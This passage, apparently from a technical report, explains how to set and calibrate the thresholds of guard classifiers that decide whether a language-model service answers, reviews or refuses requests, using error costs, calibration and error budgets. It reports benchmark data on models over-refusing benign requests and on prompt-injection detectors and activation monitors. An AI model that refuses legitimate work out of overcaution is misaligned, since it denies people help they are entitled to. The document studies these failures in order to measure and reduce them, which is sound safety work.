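With two cut-offs, moving one doesn't directly trade false refusals for harmful compliance. Lowering ℓ reduces the number of harmful requests that the service answers without checks and enlarges the band between the cut-offs, but the refuse band stays the same. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a guard that decides whether an AI agent should carry out an action, ask a person or refuse, is an example. After its threshold between acting and asking was shifted slightly towards acting, the guard asked fewer unnecessary questions but more often failed to ask when it should have. It still refused essentially the same share of forbidden actions, because that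 threshold doesn't affect refusals.

### Weights hidden in summary measures

An operator who picks a single best cut-off by maximising any summary measure is also judging how bad each error is, usually without stating that judgement.

Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of benign requests refused, or equivalently

J = 1 − harmful compliance rate − false refusal rate.

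J is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for random refusals. In the worked example J is highest at t = 1, where it is 0.68. The exchange rate there is exactly 1, because J gives a percentage point of either error the same weight. But if 1% of requests are harmful, a percentage point of false refusals is 99 times as many requests as a percentage point of harmful compliance. Maximising J then means treating one answered harmful request as being as bad as 99 refused harmless ones. If half the requests were harmful, it would mean treating the two mistakes as equally bad. An operator might agree with either ratio, but it would be odd to set the ratio by the share of requests that are harmful.

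*RefusalBench* used J to rank its 19 models. For each protein-design task, it counted refusing the version with the most dangerous target as correct and refusing the benign version as an error. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign trials, so its J could not have exceeded 0.234 even if it had refused every dangerous request. This ranking is much more informative than one by refusal rate alone, but it still assumes that models should refuse the dangerous versions, which describe legitimate research. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7 both refused every trial of a separate set of 15 prompts with the openly stated aim of making something more harmful.

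*RefusalBench* labels a J below 0.2 as poor discrimination, but a badly placed cut-off can also produce a low J. In the worked example, J falls to 0.16 at t = 3, while the AUROC is still 0.92. The Prompt Guard classifiers seem to have had both poor discrimination and a badly placed cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, they flagged a larger share of benign inputs than of attacks, so their J values were −0.03 and −0.05.

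F1 is another common choice. With TP for harmful requests refused, FP for benign requests refused and FN for harmful requests answered,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 formula gives each wrong refusal the same weight as each wrong answer and leaves out benign requests that the service answers correctly. Its value and the cut-off that maximises it both depend on prevalence. In the worked example, if half the requests are harmful, F1 is highest at a cut-off of about 0.85, which lets through 12.5% of harmful requests. If 1% are harmful, F1 is highest at about 2.5, which lets through 69%. An operator who maximises F1 on a balanced test set would choose a very different cut-off from one who maximises it on real traffic, even with the same risk score.

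F1 is a defensible measure for ranking guard models on one fixed test set, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a cut-off. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, calls F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness" and also reports the false positive and false negative rates. Jain and colleagues mention two ways to set their cut-off, maximising F1 or aiming for a given rate of false refusals. Only the second lets the operator control how often the service turns harmless users away.

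### Whether the trade-off also appears between models

The argument at the start of this section applies to one score on one set of requests. It doesn't imply that a model that refuses more harmless requests than another will answer fewer harmful ones.

Evidence from 2024 suggested that models that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more safe ones too. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models on OR-Bench by how many prompts of each kind they refused, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings. They concluded that most models trade more wrong refusals for greater safety. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo fit the pattern. The share of hard but safe prompts that they refused fell from 57.4% to 38.4% and then 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

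Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured both errors in 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.032 between them, which is practically zero. These are some of their results on OR-Bench prompts:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
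| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

DeepSeek and Llama look like two points on the same trade-off. Qwen does well on both measures, and Airavata, a model for Indian languages, does badly on both. Al Hasan and Biswas call the two errors "effectively orthogonal" and say that you can tell almost nothing about a model's vulnerability to harmful prompts from its refusal rate.

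That claim is too strong for the data. The OR-Bench rates in the paper's appendix reproduce the correlation of −0.032, but removing one model, Airavata, changes it to about −0.40. A rank correlation, the kind Cui and colleagues used, is less sensitive to extreme values and comes to about −0.31 across all 21 models. Both results suggest a modest trade-off, though with so few models either could be due to chance.

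The measurements of harmful compliance are also unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The two judges' refusal rates for the models correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Noise of this kind pushes any correlation towards zero. One of the researchers checked 50 cases in which the judges had disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. Those numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases.

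The two studies also measured different things. Cui and colleagues compared refusals of toxic prompts with refusals of benign ones, so a model that tends to refuse anything suspicious scores high on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a toxic prompt as a failure only if the answer was harmful, so a model can avoid failures by answering safely, without refusing more benign prompts. The studies also used different benign prompts. Llama 3 8B refused 69.3% of Cui and colleagues' hard subset, but only 11.1% of the benign prompts in the later study. The models in both studies are no longer current, and the later study included no closed models.

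The two error rates can have zero correlation across models even if there is a strict trade-off between them within every model. Suppose two systems match the worked example, except that their mean scores for harmful requests are 3 and 1 instead of 2, and each system's cut-off is halfway between its two means. Both error rates are then 6.7% for the system with the larger gap and 30.9% for the other. Differences in discrimination, as in this example, make the two error rates rise together across systems, while differences in caution make one rise as the other falls. In a group of models that differ in both ways, the two effects can cancel out and leave no correlation.

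Changing one model's behaviour gives more direct evidence of the trade-off. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling four models to be helpful and safe, all four refused more toxic prompts and more benign ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more benign ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more toxic prompts and 10% more benign ones. The system prompt raised both refusal rates, as a lower cut-off would, though it isn't itself a cut-off. The trade-off was much better for Mistral Large, whose refusals rose more for toxic prompts than for benign ones.

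An operator has to compare models at the same false refusal rate to tell a better model from a more cautious one. At a cut-off of 0.5, GPT-5.5 missed far fewer prompt injections than Jev, but it also flagged 13.0% of benign inputs, compared with 4.8% for Jev. Those figures alone don't show which model has the better score. When both were compared at a 1% false refusal rate, Jev did better.

The comparison is possible even when only one system has an adjustable cut-off. Under one reading of its responses, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 8.0% of the harmless records in *BioFirewall* and 83.0% of the hazardous ones. With its cut-off set to flag 8.0% of the harmless records too, the gate caught 98.8% of the hazardous ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) applies the same method to monitors that read a model's internal activations. It sets each monitor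 to flag as many benign prompts as the model refuses, and finds that the monitors then do no better than the model's own refusals.

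## Setting the cut-offs from the costs of each error

An operator who picks a cut-off by maximising J or F1 accepts that measure's judgement of how bad each error is. The alternative is to put numbers on the errors and calculate the cut-offs from them. The calculation needs a score p that is a true probability, so that 5% of the requests scoring 0.05 are harmful. It also needs three costs in the same unit:

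- M, the cost of answering a harmful request
- F, the cost of refusing a benign request
- d, the cost of a review, including the reviewer's time and the user's wait

### With a perfect reviewer

Suppose the reviewer never makes a mistake. A request with probability p of being harmful has an expected cost of pM if the service answers it, (1 − p)F if the service refuses it, and d if it goes to review. The best rule takes the cheapest of the three. Answering costs less than review when p is below d/M, and refusing costs less than review when p is above 1 − d/F, so

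- ℓ = d/M
- h = 1 − d/F

Lan and colleagues use F = 1, M = 100 and d = 0.5 as illustrative costs, which give ℓ = 0.005 and h = 0.5. A request with a 2% chance of being harmful would on average cost 2 to answer, 0.98 to refuse and 0.5 to review, so it goes to review. The refuse cut-off, h, doesn't depend on M, because neither a refusal nor a perfect review lets any harm through.

Without a reviewer, the best single cut-off is p = F/(M + F), the point where pM = (1 − p)F. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses this as the baseline that human review must improve on. With the costs above, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The common default of 0.5 would be right only if the two errors were equally bad.

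At the single cut-off, answering and refusing have the same expected cost, MF/(M + F). At any other score, one of them has a lower expected cost. Review is therefore worthwhile only if its cost, d, is below MF/(M + F), which is 0.99 in this example. If d is higher, there is no middle band.

This reasoning extends Chow's reject option to unequal costs, and it also applies outside language models. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses it to decide when an expert should check a forecast of river temperatures that endanger salmon. The paper assigns a cost of 100 to a missed day of dangerously warm water, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. These costs give ℓ = 0.01 and h = 0.667, so the chance of error can be up to 1% when the system declares a day safe and up to 33% when it raises the alarm.

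### With a reviewer who makes mistakes

Let β be the share of harmful requests that the reviewer wrongly answers, and α the share of benign requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses. A review then costs d + pβM + (1 − p)αF on average. Comparing this with the cost of answering and the cost of refusing gives

- ℓ = (d + αF) / ((1 − β)M + αF)
- h = ((1 − α)F − d) / ((1 − α)F + βM)

Medicine has the same pair of thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor can rule a disease out, treat it, or order a test that is sometimes wrong. The test is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is between the two thresholds, which depend on the test's accuracy.

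With β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, ℓ rises slightly, from 0.005 to 0.0063, but h falls from 0.5 to 0.068. Almost all of that fall comes from the harmful requests the reviewer misses. If the reviewer's only errors were wrong refusals, h would be 0.44. Refusing a request with a 50% chance of being harmful has an expected cost of 0.5. Sending it to this reviewer has an expected cost of about 3, of which 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 comes from the 5% chance of missing a harmful request.

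The band shrinks from half of the probability scale to about 6% of it. The share of traffic in the band may fall much less, because few requests have a probability between 0.068 and 0.5. The table below uses the earlier example, where benign scores average 0, harmful scores average 2, and 1% of requests are harmful. The cut-offs apply to each score after it is converted to a probability.

| | No review | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer |
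|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | 0.0099 | 0.005 and 0.5 | 0.0063 and 0.068 |
| Requests reviewed | 0% | 26% | 20% |
| Harmful compliance rate | 15.7% | 8.9% | 12.8% |
| False refusal rate | 16.0% | 0.05% | 4.3% |
| Cost per 1,000 requests | 316 | 220 | 271 |

The fallible reviewer still reduces the total cost by about 14%. The main change is that the service refuses suspicious requests outright, whereas it would have sent them to a perfect reviewer.

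For a fallible reviewer, the band exists only if the review cost d is below (1 − α − β) × MF/(M + F). The first factor is the reviewer's Youden's J, so a reviewer who does no better than chance isn't worth using even if d is zero. Lan and colleagues tuned their reviewer, GPT-5.5, to miss as few attacks as possible. On the 1,000 labelled examples used for tuning, it missed none but wrongly flagged 98.6% of benign inputs. Its J was therefore 0.014, and a review would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about 0.014. At the assumed cost of 0.5, refusing an input outright always has a lower expected cost than asking this reviewer.

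These formulas treat α and β as the same for every request, but requests in the middle band are probably harder to judge than most. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for data that software reads from documents and lists other complications, including uneven skill among reviewers, queue delays and correlated errors. Correlated errors are a particular danger when the reviewer is another language model, because it may miss the same attacks that received low scores. An operator should therefore measure α and β on requests from the middle band.

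### Who sets the costs

Multiplying all three costs by the same number leaves the cut-offs unchanged, so the operator needs only their ratios. The cost of a review is the easiest to estimate, from wages or computing bills and from how many users give up while waiting. The ratio M/F is a value judgement. The operator can elicit it by asking people how many harmless users it would be acceptable to turn away to prevent one harmful answer, or at what probability of harm they would be indifferent between answering and refusing. An answer of 10% to the second question implies that M/F is 9, and an answer of 1% implies that it is 99.

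Doctors make the same judgement when they decide whether to treat. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Medical researchers have studied these thresholds since 1975, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine them. The thresholds also vary with how much weight individual doctors and patients give each risk.

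In a language model service, different people bear the costs. The operator pays for reviews, users are wrongly refused, and the victims of a harmful answer may never have used the service. An operator that sets the costs alone has an incentive to give its own more weight than other people's. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends estimating the costs or setting them through a documented policy process, which at least lets others challenge the numbers.

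An operator can also check a proposed ratio against the cut-off it already uses. With prevalence π, a single cut-off minimises total cost only if

M/F = (1 − π) / (π × exchange rate),

where the exchange rate is the number of points of harmful compliance added for each point of false refusals removed. In the worked example with 1% of requests harmful, a cut-off that wrongly refuses 1% of benign requests implies that a harmful answer is only 7 times as bad as a wrong refusal. One that wrongly refuses 5% implies a ratio of 27. A ratio of 100 means refusing 16% of benign requests. An operator who finds 16% intolerable either doesn't believe the ratio or needs a better score or a reviewer.

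*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports a similar calculation for models that accept images. Attaching an image canvas to a request can make such a model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, a harmful answer would have to be 280 to 670 times as bad as a wrong refusal for the canvas to be worthwhile. At 0.1%, it would have to be thousands of times as bad.

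The ratio doesn't have to be very precise. Suppose the true ratio in the worked example is 100 and there is no review. If an operator sets the cut-off for a ratio of 50 or 200, the loss from errors is about 9% above the minimum. If the operator sets it for 10, the loss is about 80% above the minimum. It is therefore worth debating whether a harmful answer is 10 or 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, but not whether it is 80 or 100 times as bad.

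Weighing the two errors this way can also help choose between models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran ten open-weight moderators on the same balanced set of about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 27.2% of benign items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 9.8% and missed 54.1%. If 5% of items are harmful and both errors are equally bad, OLMo's errors are less than half as bad in total as Gemma's. If 1% are harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo's errors are nearly twice as bad in total.

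### Different costs for different harms

A service that screens for several kinds of harm has no reason to use one value of M for all of them. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that systems must be able to change it as the stakes rise. The table shows how the cut-offs change with M if F stays at 1, d stays at 0.5, and the reviewer is the same fallible one as before.

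| M | No review | ℓ and h, perfect reviewer | ℓ and h, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.30 and 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.063 and 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.005 and 0.5 | 0.0063 and 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 and 0.5 | 0.00063 and 0.0079 |

For the gravest harms, the service would refuse any request with at least a 0.8% chance of being harmful, because it can't rely on the reviewer to catch harmful requests. If the reviewer missed 0.1% of them instead of 5%, h in the last row would rise from 0.0079 to 0.21.

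If the system gives a separate probability for each kind of harm, the expected cost of answering is the sum of each harm's probability times its cost. For a request with a 3% chance of being an insult (M = 10) and a 0.2% chance of seeking help with a weapon (M = 1,000), the expected cost is 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. Most of that comes from the less likely harm, which a single 3.2% probability of "harmful" would hide.

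F varies too. Refusing a biologist's routine protein-design request may stop a day's work, while refusing a person in crisis may do serious harm. *The Uncontrolled Variable* also notes that a refused user can often get the same answer elsewhere, which makes a wrong refusal less harmful but also means that a correct refusal prevents less harm.

### Testing whether the score is a probability

The formulas give sensible cut-offs only if the scores match real frequencies. An operator can check this with a reliability diagram, sorting labelled requests into bins by score and plotting the share of harmful requests in each bin against the bin's average score. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If only 60% of the requests in the bin around 0.9 are harmful, its point lies well below the diagonal.

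The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. With n_b of the N requests in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share harmful in bin b − average score in bin b|.

Some studies use a version of ECE that compares a model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label was correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) do this in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, as does Hu. This version treats scores of 0.02 and 0.98 alike, since both mean 98% confidence. Suppose a model gives half of requests a score of 0.02 and half a score of 0.98. If 4% of the low-scoring requests and all of the high-scoring ones are harmful, the model is right 98% of the time. That matches its confidence, so this ECE is zero, even though the low scores understate the risk by half. An operator setting cut-offs should use the version based on the probability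 of harm.

The 2024 study tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. Average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. Calibration was worse under jailbreak attacks. On one set of attack prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite a high F1 of 92.8%.

Recent tests had similar results. All six general-purpose models in Hu's comparison were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368. The four dedicated guards had an average ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks with no known overlap with their training data. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, and finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify well but their confidence scores are less reliable. It also counts how often each guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. These errors matter a great deal for cut-offs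 because they are likely to go unreviewed.

A decision model's calibration also depends on the task. Jev's ECE was 0.034 on WildGuardMix, but Messoudi and Mansar measured 0.290 on SciDocs, where the model judges whether a scientific document is relevant to a query. Jev still ranked the SciDocs examples well, with an AUROC of 0.917. On a set of prompt injections, Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.968 but an ECE of 0.474. A model can therefore rank requests well and still give probabilities that are too inaccurate for a cost calculation.

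A model can also have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still classify poorly. In Hu's test, OLMo had almost the lowest ECE of the six general-purpose models, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. Messoudi and Mansar compared a small open decision model, Kev, before and after extra training. On one relevance task, the original had the lower ECE (0.051, against 0.160 after training) but was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.599, against 0.810 after training.

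### Why a low ECE isn't enough

ECE averages the error over all requests, while a comply cut-off depends on the requests with low scores. Messoudi and Mansar's identity for the false omission rate, introduced above in words, makes the connection exact. Write m(s) for the true share of requests with score s that are harmful. If the service answers every request that scores below a cut-off τ, the false omission rate is

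R(τ) = E[S | S < τ] + E[m(S) − S | S < τ].

The false omission rate is the average of m(S) over the answered requests. The identity adds and subtracts the average score of those requests, which splits the rate into two terms. The first term, the average score, is at most τ. The second, the average of m(S) − S, is at most the average calibration gap over all requests divided by the share of requests answered.

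That bound is too loose for the cut-offs that realistic costs produce. Suppose the average gap is about 0.034, Jev's ECE on WildGuardMix, and the service answers half of all requests. With a cut-off of 0.005, the bound allows up to 0.005 + 0.034/0.5, or about 7.3%, of the answered requests to be harmful. The real rate may well be far lower, but the ECE isn't enough to establish that. When Messoudi and Mansar used the tolerated rate as the cut-off, the actual rate exceeded it in 42% of the settings they could measure.

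A small calibration error can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose 900 requests have an average score of 0.004 and 1% of them are harmful, while another 100 have an average score of 0.9 and 85% are harmful. The ECE is about 0.01. With a comply cut-off of ℓ = 0.005 and a cost of M = 100 for answering a harmful request, answering the 900 low-scoring requests costs an average of 1 each, while reviewing them would cost 0.5 each.

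The only reliable check is to label many requests with scores near the cut-off. If 5 out of 1,000 such requests turn out to be harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Yu and colleagues had this difficulty with their river forecasts. They trained a model on 1,195 days to predict when the forecast would be wrong, which required estimating risks near 1%. The model ranked errors slightly better than the forecast's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). But decisions based on the model cost 0.567 a day, compared with 0.416 for decisions based on the forecast's confidence, and sent more days to review.

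### Rescaling the scores

If the scores rank requests well but don't match frequencies, an operator can rescale them. Both common methods start from the log-odds of the score, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), or from the classifier's raw output. They then convert it back with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

- Platt scaling uses σ(az + b).
- Temperature scaling uses σ(z/T).

The operator chooses the constants that make the adjusted scores best fit a set of labelled examples. A temperature above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5. Platt scaling can also shift every score up or down, which helps if a model's scores are too high or too low everywhere. As long as the slope a in Platt scaling is positive, both methods keep the scores in the same order, so they can't improve AUROC.

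Temperature scaling changes decisions at the cut-offs set from error costs, though not at a cut-off of 0.5. With T = 2, a raw score of 0.005 becomes 0.066, so a request at the edge of the comply band moves well into the middle band. When Lan and colleagues rescaled the larger Prompt Guard classifier, the attacks it had missed got much higher scores, so with ℓ = 0.005, many more of them should go to review.

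Hu found that one temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at T = 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) used a single temperature to reduce the ECE of a better-calibrated guard, which gives only a label, from 4.3% to 1.5%.

The gains were much smaller in the 2024 study. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets, partly because some of those had no validation data. Average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3% for the first Llama Guard, and stayed at 16.1% for Llama Guard 3. Hu fitted the temperatures on half of the mixture used to test them. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a temperature is dependable only on requests like those the operator fitted it on.

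Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. It measures how the guard classifies a blank prompt and corrects for that bias. This reduced the average ECE of Llama Guard 2 from 22.9% to 20.0%, but increased WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%, so an operator can't rely on it without labelled data to check the result.

Monotone rescaling can't separate requests that have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested a guard that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. Asking a model to state its confidence from 1 to 10 has a similar problem, because a ten-point scale can't distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 5% one. However, Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities.

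Lan and colleagues compared raw and temperature-scaled scores on their 47,611 prompt-injection examples. They report ECE, the Brier score and log loss, all of which are better when lower. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each example's score and its outcome (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise). Log loss penalises confident mistakes especially heavily.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
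|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.432 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M, raw | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.064 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M, scaled | 0.571 | 0.439 | 1.104 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M, raw | 0.801 | 0.794 | 4.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M, scaled | 0.607 | 0.495 | 1.259 |
| GPT-5.5, raw | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5.5, scaled | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.550 |

Lan and colleagues conclude that Jev's training for calibrated probabilities gave it no consistent advantage over an ordinary classifier with a fitted temperature. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because they fitted its temperature on examples from the target task but did not adjust Jev's scores.

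None of these results is good. Because 88.2% of the examples are attacks, a forecaster that gave every input an attack probability of 0.88 would beat every row of the table without being able to tell an attack from a benign input. It would have an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.10 and a log loss of 0.36. This unusual mixture may explain much of the poor performance, and Lan and colleagues warn against applying the figures to real traffic.

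### Correcting for prevalence

Even a perfectly calibrated score is calibrated only for a particular mix of harmful and benign requests. Test sets are often about half harmful, and real traffic usually isn't. If harmful requests make up a share π of the test set and π′ of real traffic, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where the odds are p/(1 − p). A score of 0.9 on a half-harmful set has odds of 9. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, the new odds are 9/999, so the probability is about 0.9%. Roughly 99 out of 100 real requests with that score are harmless.

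The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. A given score is some number of times more common among harmful requests than among benign ones, and that ratio doesn't depend on the share of requests that are harmful. In Platt scaling, the correction changes the constant b. Temperature scaling can't make this change because it doesn't shift the scores. Hu suggests that a deployer can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on a validation set, but this works only if that set has the same share of harmful requests as the deployer's traffic.

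An operator can leave the scores alone and correct the cut-offs instead. For a score calibrated on a half-harmful set, the costs used so far (F = 1, M = 100 and d = 0.5) give these cut-offs:

| Real requests that are harmful | ℓ and h, perfect reviewer | ℓ and h, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 and 0.5 | 0.0063 and 0.068 |
| 1% | 0.33 and 0.99 | 0.39 and 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.83 and 0.999 | 0.86 and 0.986 |

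Without the correction, if one request in 1,000 is harmful and ℓ is left at 0.005, the service would waste reviews on requests that have only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being harmful.

The correction assumes that harmful and benign requests each have the same score distribution in real traffic as in the test set. A test set full of harmless prompts that look dangerous breaks that assumption. Such prompts are rarer in real traffic, so a high score there is stronger evidence of harm than the corrected figure suggests. Attackers who learn to reword their requests create the opposite problem, because more harmful requests then have low scores.

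The operator also has to know the prevalence of harmful requests. If 10 requests in a random sample of 10,000 are harmful, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected odds are uncertain by the same factor. A sample of real traffic is still the best source, because the operator can use it to estimate the prevalence and to check the corrected probabilities.

### Scores that measure severity

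A risk score may express how serious a violation is instead of how likely it is. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a moderator that scores text from 0 to 100, in five 20-point tiers from benign to extreme. Their default cut-offs are 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. They argue that platforms need adjustable cut-offs because their rules differ. X, for example, permits consensually produced adult content with a label, while some Reddit communities restrict it.

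To test the idea, they had people assign the five tiers to 4,000 prompts and responses, then drew the line between safe and unsafe in three places, from strict to loose. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0% under the strict policy to 67.1% under the loose one, even with a new cut-off for each policy. FlexGuard's lowest F1 was 78.3% with retuned cut-offs and 76.6% with the defaults. Training a classifier only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels does little to teach it to rank extreme requests above moderate ones, so moving its cut-off is a poor way to change how strict it is.

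When Ding and colleagues call their FlexGuard severity score calibrated, they don't mean that a score of 60 is a 60% chance of a violation. They had a language model score the training examples, then restricted the scores to 0–40 for examples labelled safe and 30–100 for those labelled unsafe. An operator therefore can't compare the score with d/M, but it can label some requests under its own policy and use Platt scaling to turn the score into a probability of violating that policy.

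That conversion discards severity, which the cost calculation also needs. A rubric that gives a probability for each severity level keeps both. Suppose answering a request at levels 0 to 4 costs 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 respectively. A request that is certainly at level 2 costs 10. One with an even chance of being at level 0 or level 4 has the same mean level but an expected cost of 500. The operator should therefore multiply each level's probability by its cost and add the results.

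## Setting the cut-offs to stay within an error budget

An operator who can't say how many wrong refusals are as bad as one harmful answer may still know how much of each error it can accept. It may have promised customers to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests, or a regulator may limit the share of harmful requests that it answers. A limit of this kind is an error budget. The cut-off then follows from the Neyman-Pearson rule in statistics, which keeps one error rate within its budget and makes the other as low as possible. With a single cut-off t and a budget α for false refusals, the rule is:

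minimise F₁(t), subject to 1 − F₀(t) ≤ α,

where F₁(t) is the harmful compliance rate and 1 − F₀(t) the false refusal rate, as before. Raising the cut-off can only add harmful compliance, so the best choice is the lowest cut-off that meets the budget.

In the earlier worked example, a single cut-off that keeps either error at 5% leaves the other at 36.1%. With two cut-offs, each cut-off has its own error budget. The comply cut-off limits how many harmful requests the service answers outright, and the refuse cut-off limits how many benign requests it refuses outright.

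An error budget still implies a cost ratio, which an operator can calculate with the formula in the previous section. If the ratio seems absurd, the operator should change the budget.

### Why the best-looking cut-off often breaks its budget

The operator doesn't know the true score distributions and has to set the cut-off from a sample. The lowest cut-off that refuses no more than 5% of the benign requests in the sample can still refuse more than 5% of benign requests overall. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on simulated data from the same two bell curves as the worked example. They drew 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 points, about half of them benign, and set a cut-off from each data set. Only about half of the cut-offs had a true false refusal rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation,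 which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

The method fails this often because it always sets the cut-off right at the limit of the budget. The cut-off ends up too low when the sample happens to contain few high-scoring benign requests and too high when it contains many, and each happens about half the time. A larger sample makes the violations smaller but hardly any less frequent.

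Tong and colleagues give a formula for the chance of a violation. Sort n benign scores from lowest to highest, and refuse everything that scores above the k-th. The true false refusal rate exceeds α only if at least k of the n scores lie below the point that separates the top α of all benign requests from the rest. Each score lies below that point with probability 1 − α, so the chance of a violation is at most

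v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With 500 benign scores and a 5% budget, the obvious method uses k = 475, which leaves 25 scores above the cut-off. The formula then gives a 55% chance of a violation.

They fix a tolerated chance of violation, δ, and take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. With δ = 5%, k becomes 484, so only 16 of the 500 benign requests (3.2%) can score above the cut-off. In the worked example, the true false refusal rate would then average about 3.4%, but this safety margin would raise the harmful compliance rate from 36% to about 43%. The margin can be smaller with a larger sample.

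The scores don't have to be probabilities, since the method uses only their order. But the examples used to set the cut-off must be separate from those used to train the score, and they must be independent draws from the same distribution as future requests.

### How RISA sets its two cut-offs

Chang and colleagues needed two budgets, one for each of RISA's cut-offs. They used 100 harmful and 75 benign prompts and allowed an error rate ε of 5% on each side. The procedure has four steps:

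1. Score every prompt exactly as the running system would, with the hand-written rules first and the probe second. Drop any prompt that has no usable score.
2. Sort the n₁ harmful scores and the n₀ benign scores separately.
3. Calculate k₁ = ε(n₁ + 1) and k₀ = ε(n₀ + 1), and round both down.
4. Put ℓ just below the k₁-th lowest harmful score, and h just above the k₀-th highest benign score.

The harmful prompts therefore set the comply cut-off, and the benign prompts set the refuse cut-off. If every prompt has a usable score, k₁ is 5.05 rounded down to 5, and k₀ is 3.8 rounded down to 3. The comply cut-off is then just below the fifth-lowest harmful score, and the refuse cut-off is just above the third-highest benign score. "Just below" means the next smaller number the computer can represent, so prompts that tie with the boundary score go to the middle band. Without ties, four of the 100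 harmful prompts fall in the comply band and two of the 75 benign prompts fall in the refuse band.

The error bounds depend on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration prompts and a new prompt is equally likely. This is true if they are random draws from the same source. A new harmful prompt has the same chance of taking any of the 101 places in the ranking. It falls in the comply band only if it takes one of the five lowest, so the probability is at most 5/101, or about 4.95%. By the same reasoning, the probability that a new benign prompt falls in the refuse band is at most 3/76, or about 3.9%. Both bounds apply only to prompts that have a usable score.

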